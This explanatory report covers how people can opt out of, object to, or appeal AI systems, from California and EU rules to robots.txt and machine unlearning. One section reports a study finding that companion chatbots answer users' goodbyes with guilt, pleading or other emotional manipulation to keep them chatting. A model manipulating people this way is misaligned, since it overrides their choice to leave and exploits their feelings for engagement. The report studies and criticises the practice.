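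A refusal should also last. One user reported that a ChatGPT policy update had switched their data-sharing preference back to "yes". Even without a reset, a deployer can keep asking until people tire of saying no. For the sale and sharing of personal data, California's privacy law makes businesses wait at least 12 months after a refusal before asking again. Turning off training stops a developer from using conversations for training in future, but it does not normally remove what an existing model has already learned from them.

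### What California will require

California has turned several of these design choices into legal duties. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (*CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). The rules cover areas including employment, finance, housing and education, according to the National Law Review. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties (*California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025), so there is no record yet of how the opt-out works in practice.

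A business must give people a notice before it uses the system on them. According to *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the notice must explain how the business will decide about people who opt out and tell them that it is not allowed to retaliate. If the business offers no opt-out because it relies on an exception, it must name the exception. Otherwise, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, it must provide at least two ways to opt out. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes one of them, a separate link on the business's website titled "Opt-Out of Automated Decision-Making Technology". A second method helps people who deal with the business by telephone or on paper.

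The privacy law itself bans retaliation, and it mentions employees, job applicants and independent contractors as well as customers. The ban meets the first condition for an uncoerced channel, that people suffer no penalty for objecting. But people can enforce it only if they can show that the company penalized them for refusing, and a rejected job applicant rarely sees how the company treated everyone else.

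All these duties depend on the definition of the technology. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a system counts if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if it meets three requirements:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
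- The reviewer examines the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A manager who approves 200 rankings an hour without opening a file does not satisfy this test. If a manager does satisfy it, the decision falls outside the rules, as the law firm Manatt explains in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, so the business owes no notice or opt-out. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered systems that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, which would have included many tools that rank or score people for a manager.

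One argument for the narrower version is that a business that puts a competent person in charge of each decision gives everyone some of what an opt-out would have given only to those who asked. But an applicant who receives no notice cannot tell whether a manager considered her file, as the business claims, and she may not think to ask.

There are also exceptions for employers and schools. When deciding whether to hire or admit someone, a business need not offer an opt-out from a system it uses only to assess whether that person can do the job or course. Another exception covers systems that only allocate work or set pay. In both cases the system must work for its purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate, but these conditions don't help people who object to being judged by software at all. An applicant might therefore have no right to refuse an AI interview, and a warehouse worker might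 have no right to refuse software that assigns her shifts.

### An appeal in place of an opt-out

California also lets a business replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Applicants have to accept whichever option the business chooses.

A woman applying for a flat from a Californian letting company that scores applicants might be offered either an opt-out or an appeal. With an opt-out, she can have a person decide from the start without giving a reason, but she has to choose before she knows whether the model would have accepted her. With an appeal, she may be accepted immediately, and she only needs to act if she is turned down. She could then send evidence that an eviction in her file belongs to someone else with the same name. An appeal may be better for applicants who don't object to the model and only want to correct its mistakes.

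It also has drawbacks for her. She can't keep her data out of the model, and she can ask for a human decision only after a refusal, so the reviewer starts from a "no". She has to find an error, which an opt-out would not require. Delay may be the most serious drawback. If the model rejects her on Monday and the company lets the flat on Wednesday, she still has nowhere to live when the reviewer agrees with her on Friday. The company could hold the flat until the appeal ends, but another tenant would then have to wait.

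The exception also works much better for people who object to a particular result than for people who think no landlord should use scores to choose tenants.

Businesses may prefer appeals to opt-outs because they cost less. Suppose the letting company receives 1,000 applications and rejects 300. If 5 per cent of applicants opted out, staff would have to make 50 decisions from scratch. If 10 per cent of rejected applicants appealed, staff would have to review 30 decisions. The company would save on staff partly because some people with a good case gave up after the first refusal. It could avoid this by offering both options, so that people with a strong objection could decline at the start and everyone else could still appeal.

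### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Ending a conversation is also a way of opting out, and on companion apps, which offer simulated friends and partners, many people do it by saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two other collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. When users say goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave while it still has time to respond.

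The researchers then examined six popular companion apps. On each app, they had a language model play the user 200 times, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the companions' replies to the goodbyes. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative. The companion might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something worth staying for, plead not to be abandoned, or describe grabbing the user's arm. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. It was zero on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellbeing.

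An earlier version of the paper reported manipulative replies to 43 per cent of 1,200 farewells on six apps. The latest version reports 37 per cent and leaves out Flourish, which had no manipulative replies. Leaving it out raises the average, so the count for the other apps must have changed. With Flourish included, the latest rate is 31 per cent of all 1,200. The abstract still presents the 37 per cent as a share of 1,200 farewells, and calls them "real" although a language model wrote the user's side of the conversation.

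The audit does not show that the companies designed these replies. On some apps users create many of the characters, so a clingy reply might come from a character's description or from the model's training. Chai carries advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, so advertising alone does not predict the behaviour. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without protest. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of the interfaces of five widely used companion apps, found substantial dark patterns and many game-like features, so a goodbye is probably not the only time these apps press people to stay.

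De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants then saw a button for ending the conversation and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

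| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

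All five replies kept people longer. The paper's headline claim is a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by close to that much, from a base of about one message for every four people. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages in all five conditions, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied after the manipulative message. In 75 per cent of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, often politely, as if they might hurt Jessie's feelings.

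In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. But these were paid participants talking to a chatbot they hadn't used before. People who have confided in an AI companion for a year may find it harder to leave, or may have learned to ignore its messages urging them to stay.

The replies fail the condition that people should not be manipulated, even though the button for leaving was always available. The table also suggests that customers can't be relied on to punish companies for the practice. People who read the hint rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. The reply that kept people longest was also one of the two that put them off least.

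### China's exit rule

China now has a rule about leaving such a conversation. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued it on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and it took effect on 15 July. It covers services for the public in China that imitate a person's character and maintain an emotional relationship with users. Just Security notes that it exempts ordinary customer service and question-answering tools.

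Article 19 requires providers to offer users a convenient way to leave, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. When a user asks to leave, for example through a window control, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. According to Mayer Brown's (2026) summary, the draft already required a prompt stop when users pressed a button or typed a keyword. The final text names continued conversation as a form of obstruction, which is close to the practice that De Freitas and colleagues studied.

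The rule's effect depends on what counts as asking to leave. If "I'm going to head off now" is enough, a companion that answers "before you go" is probably breaking the rule. If only a button or a set keyword counts, the companion can still urge people who say goodbye in ordinary words to stay. The article's list of methods is open-ended, which favours the broader reading, but regulators will have to decide.

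Other articles of the measures cover the time before a user tries to leave. Providers may not make emotional dependence a goal of the service, and must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. That last ban would be hard to apply to a service that prolongs a chat by a minute, so a specific rule on exit is useful. Unless another law provides otherwise, providers also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, and silence does not count as consent.

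The penalties are small for a large company. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if the violation harms people's lives or health. Regulators can also order the provider to stop the service, which would be a much heavier penalty.

Some users lost their AI companions without choosing to leave. Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to withdraw user-created companions from their apps on the day the measures took effect. The companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, and many users were unhappy. Providers must announce a closure, in advance if they can, but Article 19 protects only users who want to leave.

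### Who does the work, and who benefits

Even a well-designed opt-out can look like a way of passing the deployer's responsibilities to everyone else. Someone who uses 30 services and checks the settings of each for ten minutes twice a year spends ten hours a year doing so. People with less time or confidence check fewer. When Dorota declines the lender's model, it still gives lower scores to every other upholsterer with an uneven income. If the model is unfair, the lender should fix or withdraw it, whether or not anyone has opted out.

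Part of the burden is avoidable. California's regulations recognise a signal that a browser or other tool can send to every site a person visits, telling each business not to sell or share her data. They also let people authorise an agent to act for them. The signal does not cover automated decisions, but a similar one could let people state their preference about those decisions once. A signal like this would not help people who stay with the system, and that is the more serious part of the objection.

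One reply is that refusals give a deployer or regulator information they can act on for everyone. This works only if the refusal rate is not just a product of the design. Suppose Dorota's lender receives 10,000 applications and picks 1,000 of them at random. It shows those applicants two equal buttons, one for the model and one for a loan officer, with no default, and 240 of them (24 per cent) choose the loan officer. For the other 9,000 the model is the default, and 270 (3 per cent) decline it. The 3 per cent figure then mostly reflects the default, so the lender cannot cite it as proof that its customers are content.

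The lender can learn more by comparing how often different groups decline. Suppose 200 of those 1,000 applicants are self-employed and 120 of them decline the model, while 120 of the 800 employees do. The self-employed then decline at four times the rate of employees. This gives the lender a reason to examine how the model handles uneven income, though it doesn't prove that the model treats self-employed people badly, since they may just have heard a rumour. An optional question about why people declined would help the lender tell these explanations apart.

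Companies can also rely on misleading measurements. A company that judges its app by minutes of use would count the extra time from a "before you go" message as an improvement, even though most of the people who replied to manipulative farewells repeated that they wanted to leave. Opt-outs from training can also distort a developer's evidence. If the people who distrust a chatbot are the most likely to opt out, its developer will learn mainly from those who trust it.

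A high refusal rate also does not oblige anyone to act. The lender could respond to its 24 per cent refusal rate by hiding the second button. Doing so quietly would be harder if the lender had to publish the figures together with the design that produced them, or had promised in advance to review the model once refusals passed a certain level. Even an honest count would include only applicants whom the lender had asked, and many people affected by AI systems are never asked.

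## How can people object who never chose to use the system?

Dorota has no Instagram account. Suppose a customer posts a photo of her at work, with her name and mobile number in the caption, and Instagram's owner, Meta, trains an AI model on public posts. Meta can notify the customer and show him how to refuse, but it can't easily notify Dorota, and she has no account through which to complain. If she reads about the training and wants the post left out, she has to send Meta her name, her number and perhaps another photo to help it find the post.

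Europe's GDPR makes allowances for companies in this position. An organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned normally has to tell her, but Article 14 excuses it where this would take disproportionate effort. A developer that copies millions of web pages can readily claim that it would. The GDPR also lets an organisation ask for more information if it reasonably doubts the identity of the person making a request. Without such checks, a stranger could have Dorota's records erased or sent to him. But the organisation should ask only for the information it needs to find her data, and delete that information afterwards.

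Some non-users have also had to prove that a model produces information about them. In 2023 Meta offered a form for people whose data it had obtained from third parties. *Wired* reported that Meta asked artists who filled it in for evidence that their personal information had appeared in the AI's responses. An artist would have had to keep prompting the model until it produced something about her, and even if it never did, her data might still have been in the training set.

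### The right to object to training

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object when an organisation uses their data on the ground of a public task or a "legitimate interest". The second ground requires no consent, but the organisation has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. An objector has to give reasons relating to her own situation, which an opt-out would not require. The burden of proof is then on the organisation, which must stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. It normally has a month to reply. Only objections to direct marketing are unconditional.

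Meta relies on legitimate interest for its AI training. According to the Hamburg data protection authority's notice *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), from 27 May 2025 the company intended to use the public data of all adult European users of Facebook and Instagram. Registered users could object at any time, in the apps or through online forms. An objection covers what the objector has posted. Meta has said it may still process information about people who object, or who have no account, when somebody else posts it publicly. Dorota would therefore gain little by opening an account to object.

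According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on 12 May 2025 for an injunction to stop Meta's training. It lost on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises the court's reasons. Meta had shown that alternatives such as synthetic data would not work as well. It removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, used only public posts, and let people object before training began. The court also thought users could expect Meta to train on what they posted from 26 June 2024 onwards.

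Most of these reasons apply much better to users than to non-users. The customer chose to make his post public and could have read Meta's announcement, while Dorota did neither. Removing her number from the caption does protect her, if Meta's software finds it.

The court also considered sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which the GDPR protects more strictly. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court thought the ban on using such data about third parties might apply only once they ask for it to be removed from the post or the training set, though the judges were not entirely sure. If they are right, the ban does not protect a woman whose friend posts about her illness until she discovers the post and asks for the data's removal. The decision came in summary proceedings and, as Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social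 networks* (2025) notes, does not bind other courts, so another court could treat non-users differently.

Objection forms still matter to users. In October 2026, Meta announced new terms that allow it to use people's data for AI. Cole (2026) reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that people in the UK and EU could object to certain uses "for now".

### What the EU may change

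The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would state in the GDPR that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, so they would no longer have to give reasons. According to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* (2026), the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor noted that this right went further than Article 21(1) and recommended adding it to Article 21. They considered the rest of the clause unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest if they pass the test for it.

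The member states have changed their position on the clause more than once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed it in April 2026. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), in May the clause became a recital, which explains a law but is not one of its rules, and in September Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations, restored it as a full article. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, adopted its position on 21 October.

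According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's text applies the Article 21 right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. The campaign group noyb replies in *AI* (2026) that this reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because the right would apply anyway. For training on scraped posts, noyb seems right, since companies already rely on legitimate interest there. The reference could help people whose data a company uses on another ground, such as a contract. But it is weaker than the Commission's unconditional right, because objectors would still have to give reasons relating to their own situation.

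Critics disagree about how much damage the clause would do. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that it could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is lawful, and so make the right to object ineffective. European Law Blog is more cautious. It accepts that the three-part test would survive, but argues that legislators would settle in advance part of what each company now has to prove. It also notes that the Council's version extends the clause in two ways that matter to non-users. It covers the interests of third parties, so a platform could rely on it when licensing posts to a developer, and it covers operating a model as well as training one, which includes processing the prompts people type. If a customer pastes Dorota's invoice into a chatbot, the company running it is processing Dorota's data.

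None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. Another part of the Council's text would let organisations treat a request as excessive if they can show an abusive intention. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its *Digital Rulebook* (2026), gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause damage. Regulators would need to read this provision narrowly, because asking a company what data it holds is often the only way a non-user can find out whether she has anything to object to.

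### Signals for crawlers

Website owners can object without writing to each developer. Since 1994 they have used a text file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, should not visit. An owner can use it to ask OpenAI to keep its crawler, GPTBot, off the whole site while still admitting other crawlers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, standardised the format in 2022. It stated that the rules are not a form of access control, so a crawler that ignores the file can still copy the pages.

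Many publishers now use robots.txt to block AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions had closed off about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, in a single year. The figure was 28 per cent for C4's most actively maintained sources.

Crawlers don't consistently obey robots.txt. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions on a university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots that hide their identity are harder to study and presumably comply less. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search firm Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around blocks, but Perplexity disputed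 this.

The format also makes it hard to permit one use of a page and refuse another. It specifies which crawlers may visit which pages, but provides little control over how the copies are used. A newspaper that blocks Google's main crawler to keep its articles out of AI answers also risks disappearing from the search results. The IETF's AI Preferences group, set up in early 2025, is writing a vocabulary that could let a site permit search and refuse AI training. The group missed its first deadline, in August 2025. Its drafts describe how to state a preference, but leave others to decide whether anyone must respect it.

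European copyright law gives some of these signals legal force. Rightsholders can exclude online works from commercial text and data mining by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form. The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested this against LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large dataset of links to captioned images. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the terms of the agency that displayed his picture. Since at least January 2021, those terms had prohibited using bots for "downloading Content, indexing, scraping or caching". A Hamburg court dismissed his claim under an exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and doubted that software in 2021 could have read a restriction written in ordinary English. Kneschke was relying on a notice on the agency's site, and he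 could not have edited the site's robots.txt file himself.

Voluntary commitments fill part of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow robots.txt. Meta declined to sign the code. Even full compliance would not help Dorota, because whoever runs the site sets the preference, and the people in the site's photos have no say in it.

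### Removing a fake image

Someone depicted in a sexual deepfake may never have used the program that made it or the site that shows it. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gives her a way to have it removed even if she isn't a user of the site. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to run a removal procedure for intimate images published without consent, whether real or AI-generated. The person depicted, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request with her contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a short statement that she did not consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that don't comply.

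A 2024 experiment gave good reason to expect a legal deadline to help. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X, formerly Twitter. They reported half as copyright infringements, which American law gives platforms a strong incentive to act on, and X removed all 25 within 25 hours. They reported the other half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none after three weeks. The study was small and covered one platform, but the images were alike, so the difference most likely came from the reporting route.

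There is still little public evidence on the Act's own procedure. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse or how quickly they act. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expect platforms to remove lawful images as well, because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith and gives the person who posted it no right of reply. Without published figures, neither these groups nor the Act's supporters can show how often this happens.

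The procedure may also require a new request for an altered copy. The Act generally doesn't cover humiliating fakes that show someone fully clothed, and removing an image doesn't stop the program that made it from making another.

### Faces in a crowd

Refusing facial recognition is easiest where a member of staff can check identity instead. At American airports, travellers can decline a face scan and have an officer compare them with their identity document. On a street, people can avoid the camera only by taking another route or covering their faces, and either may attract attention. In 2019 a man in Romford, east London, pulled his jumper over his face as he passed a police trial of facial recognition. Officers stopped him, photographed him anyway, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after he swore at them.

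Clearview AI's system affects people who never pass a camera of this kind. The company copied billions of photos from the web and sells police forces a tool that searches them for a matching face. In 2020 Matthias Marx, a computer scientist in Hamburg, asked what the company held about him and had to send a photo of himself to find out. Hamburg's regulator later ordered Clearview to delete the numerical template it had calculated from his face. The order did not cover the photos or anyone else in the city.

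The company can keep a person who objects out of future results only if it stores some template of her face to compare with each new photo. If it deletes everything, its crawler may add her again next month. The surest way to avoid this trade-off is to stop the company from collecting faces at all, which requires a regulator.

European regulators have fined Clearview repeatedly, including €20 million each from Italy, Greece and France in 2022 and €30.5 million from the Netherlands in 2024, but the company has largely avoided paying. They also ordered it to stop and to delete people's data, with little effect because it has no office in the EU. In Britain, Clearview persuaded a tribunal in 2023 that a £7.5 million fine was outside the regulator's powers, but a higher tribunal rejected most of that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back. The same month, noyb filed a criminal complaint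 in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travel to Europe.

American litigants have achieved more. Illinois requires companies to get a person's consent before taking their faceprint. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under that law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. American courts can reach the company's customers, assets and directors. Europeans have broad legal rights, but an individual's objection to a foreign company has little effect if the regulator cannot collect a fine.

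### What a model can forget

Suppose Dorota learns about the photo only after Meta has trained its model. Meta can easily delete the post from the training set, but the model does not use that set when it produces answers. Training adjusted millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and her caption may have slightly influenced many of them.

The most reliable remedy is full retraining, in which the developer removes her data and trains a new model from the beginning, so that nothing in it can come from her post. For a large model this can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars, which no developer will spend on one objection. But when the developer trains its next model, it can leave out the data of everyone who has objected since the last one. This does not change copies of older models that other people have already downloaded.

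*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting the training data into parts, called shards, training a small model on each, and combining the models' answers by a vote. To remove a post, a developer then has to retrain only the model for the shard that contained it. Suppose a million posts make up 20 shards of 50,000, and training on all of them takes 1,000 hours. If Dorota's post is in shard 7, the developer deletes it and retrains that shard's model in about 50 hours.

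The saving shrinks as more people object. Ten objections scattered at random would affect about eight of the 20 shards, and retraining those would take about 400 hours. A hundred objections would affect nearly all the shards. In the researchers' experiments, retraining was 4.6 times faster on shopping records and 2.5 times faster on house numbers, but only 1.4 times faster on a harder image-recognition task. Each small model also trains on less data, which can make the combined answers less accurate. This is a serious drawback for language models, because much of their ability comes from training on all the data together.

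Developers can instead try approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model. They might train it to become worse at completing Dorota's caption while keeping its other answers steady. This takes hours instead of months, but it can hide information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models that still retained 21 per cent of what they were meant to forget. Storing the weights less precisely, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83 per cent, because the adjustments had been so small that rounding cancelled many of them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), models retrained on some of the forgotten facts recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on others that the retraining had not included.

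Later work is more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a new model to copy the behaviour of an unlearned one, but not its weights. Their method resisted relearning about as well as retraining on cleaned data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. That is still far too much computing for a single objection. The experiments also removed whole topics or skills from fairly small models, rather than a single detail such as an upholsterer's phone number.

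The easiest remedy is output filtering, in which a separate program blocks answers that contain certain words and the model itself stays unchanged. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name Brian Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. A filter like this stops the false statement, but it also blocks answers about anyone else named Brian Hood and misses descriptions that omit the name. It protects people only while the developer keeps it running, and someone who downloads the model can leave it out.

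According to Cornelißen, the Council's proposed text would require a company that found sensitive data in its training material to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, to filter it out of the model's outputs and keep it from third parties. An objection made before training is much more effective, because the developer can honour it completely by leaving the data out.

### What other people's data reveals

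A model can still make predictions about a person who objected, even after their data has been completely removed. Suppose Dorota's lender deletes her records and retrains its model without them. The model still learns from 4,000 other self-employed borrowers that people with uneven incomes are slightly more likely to repay late. When she next applies, it gives her almost the same score as before.

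Friends and relatives can reveal more personal things. *Information Flow Reveals Prediction Limits in Online Social Activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019) used Twitter posts to estimate how predictable people's words were. Posts from eight or nine of a person's contacts predicted that person's words about as well as the person's own posts did. In principle, contacts alone could provide about 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy. This suggests that leaving a platform protects people less if their friends stay. However, the study measured a theoretical limit on predicting words, so it does not show that a company could work out someone's illness or politics as easily.

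The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data is valuable to companies mainly because it shows how people resemble each other. If so, giving people control over their own records cannot settle whether a company should draw inferences from those resemblances. Differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change a model, has a similar consequence. The stricter this limit, the less the model reveals about Dorota's own records, and the less withdrawing them changes her score.

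How much an opt-out achieves therefore depends on what someone is afraid of. Dorota's phone number comes from one caption, and removing that caption before training keeps the number out of the model unless it appears elsewhere. An illustrator may also be able to stop a model from reproducing a particular drawing. But neither can stop a model from learning what upholsterers earn or how book covers usually look. Enough people would have to withdraw that the model could no longer learn the pattern, or someone with authority over the system would have to forbid the inference or its use. If Dorota mainly objects to her credit score, she would do better to challenge the lender's decision than to withdraw her data.

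## What must an appeal against an AI decision contain?

Suppose Dorota appeals against the lender's refusal, which she received by letter. Her file still lists a debt she has repaid, and the seller will hold the van only until the end of the month. Her appeal has seven steps, from the notice in that letter to the remedy she receives if she is right, and it can fail at any of them.

### From the letter to the remedy

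The letter first has to tell Dorota that a model scored her and that she can appeal. Otherwise she may assume that a loan officer studied her business and thought it was weak. Best practice in Australian administrative law, which Lyons and colleagues use as a pattern for appeals against algorithms, is also to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond before it is final. If the lender had told Dorota that it was about to refuse her over an unpaid debt, she could have sent her receipt the same day and avoided the need for an appeal.

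She also needs reasons, or she has to guess what to send. If the letter mentions only "our lending criteria", she might send six months of invoices to prove her income when the problem is her debt. An Australian statement of reasons gives the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. The Colorado Department of Law proposed something similar for AI in its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026). Under the draft, a company would have to name the main reasons, disclose any score behind them, and identify the data it used and any inference it drew about the person. Citing its internal policies would not be enough. If it refused someone for lack of information, it would have to say what was missing.

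Filing has to be easy enough that people do it. The Colorado draft required at least two ways to file, including an online one for any company with a website or app. People had to be able to file at any hour, in few steps and without creating an account. They also had to be able to explain what they disputed and add evidence, which Meta's moderation appeals did not allow. A company that wanted a notarised statement as proof of identity had to pay for it. It also helps if an adviser can file for someone who finds the form daunting.

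A successful appeal can still come too late. When a decision takes something away, such as a benefit or a bank account, the deployer can often suspend it until the appeal ends. Under American law, a cardholder who disputes a credit card charge in writing may withhold that amount while the card company investigates, and the company may not report it as overdue during that time. Colorado's draft likewise called for suspension "where possible". But suspending a refusal doesn't help Dorota, because she still has no loan. The lender can help her only by deciding her appeal before the seller finds another buyer. Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that many older Americans choose over the government's own coverage, must decide an appeal within 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient.

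Someone then has to reconsider the decision. Running the same model on the same data would produce 588 again. If the false debt is the only problem, the lender can delete it and rerun the model, and a human reviewer may have little to add. But Dorota also complains that the model marks down uneven incomes, and it will mark hers down every time it is run. She needs a person who can address this by reading a year of her accounts and approving the loan whatever the score.

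The reviewer should explain the result. Colorado's draft called for a response within 45 days stating the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and reasons specific to the evidence. If Dorota received only the words "decision upheld", she could not tell whether anyone had opened her receipt, and she would have little to show an ombudsman or a court.

If Dorota is right, she needs a remedy. She wants the loan, or perhaps compensation if she has lost the van and the work that depended on it. The lender should also tell the credit agency that supplied the false entry, or the next lender may refuse her for the same reason. Australian tribunals that review the merits of a decision can make a new one, whereas a court that reviews only its lawfulness must send the case back to the original decision maker. Abiri wants remedies to correct rules as well as outcomes, which would help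 other upholsterers who never appealed.

### Building a system that people can appeal against

Many of these steps depend on choices that the developer and deployer made long before Dorota applied. For example, a lender that keeps no record of which version of the model scored her, or what data it used, cannot check the score later. Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed academic work on contestable AI and distilled it into a framework of five system features and six practices for those who develop and run the system. The features correspond roughly to the steps of an appeal.

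| Feature | What it could mean at Dorota's lender | Steps it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second, independent model checks each refusal, and the refusal waits for a person if the two disagree | Suspension and review, before anyone appeals |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | A loan officer can override the score, and applicants can add facts the model lacks | Review and remedy |
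| Explanations of system behaviour | The letter says how the lender reached the decision and why it considers the decision a good one | Notice and reasons |
| Human review and intervention requests | Applicants or their advisers can ask for a reviewer and argue the case with that person | Filing, review and answer |
| Tools for scrutiny by subjects or third parties | The lender publishes how it built the model and how often it is wrong, and for whom | Reasons, and remedies that reach other people |

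The practices cover the whole life of the system. Before development starts, the organisation assesses likely harms and can reject any product that lacks a route for appeals (ex-ante safeguards). Developers then invite the people affected to dispute how the system will represent them. In the framework, this is an agonistic approach, which means keeping disagreement open and working with it. Dorota and other self-employed people could argue about uneven incomes once, at the design stage, instead of in thousands of separate appeals.

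Two more practices are quality assurance during development, which includes testing the model for bias, and quality assurance after deployment, which treats appeals as evidence of faults. Risk mitigation mainly means teaching staff and the public what the system can and cannot do. The sixth practice, third-party oversight, gives regulators, auditors and campaign groups a continuing role.

The framework comes from a small set of papers, many of which proposed measures without testing them. It is therefore more useful for checking what a designer might have forgotten than for showing that any measure works.

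### What different laws guarantee

No major law requires all seven steps for everyone.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Human intervention, a chance to state her view, and a right to contest | Since May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a right to contest | Since February 2026 |
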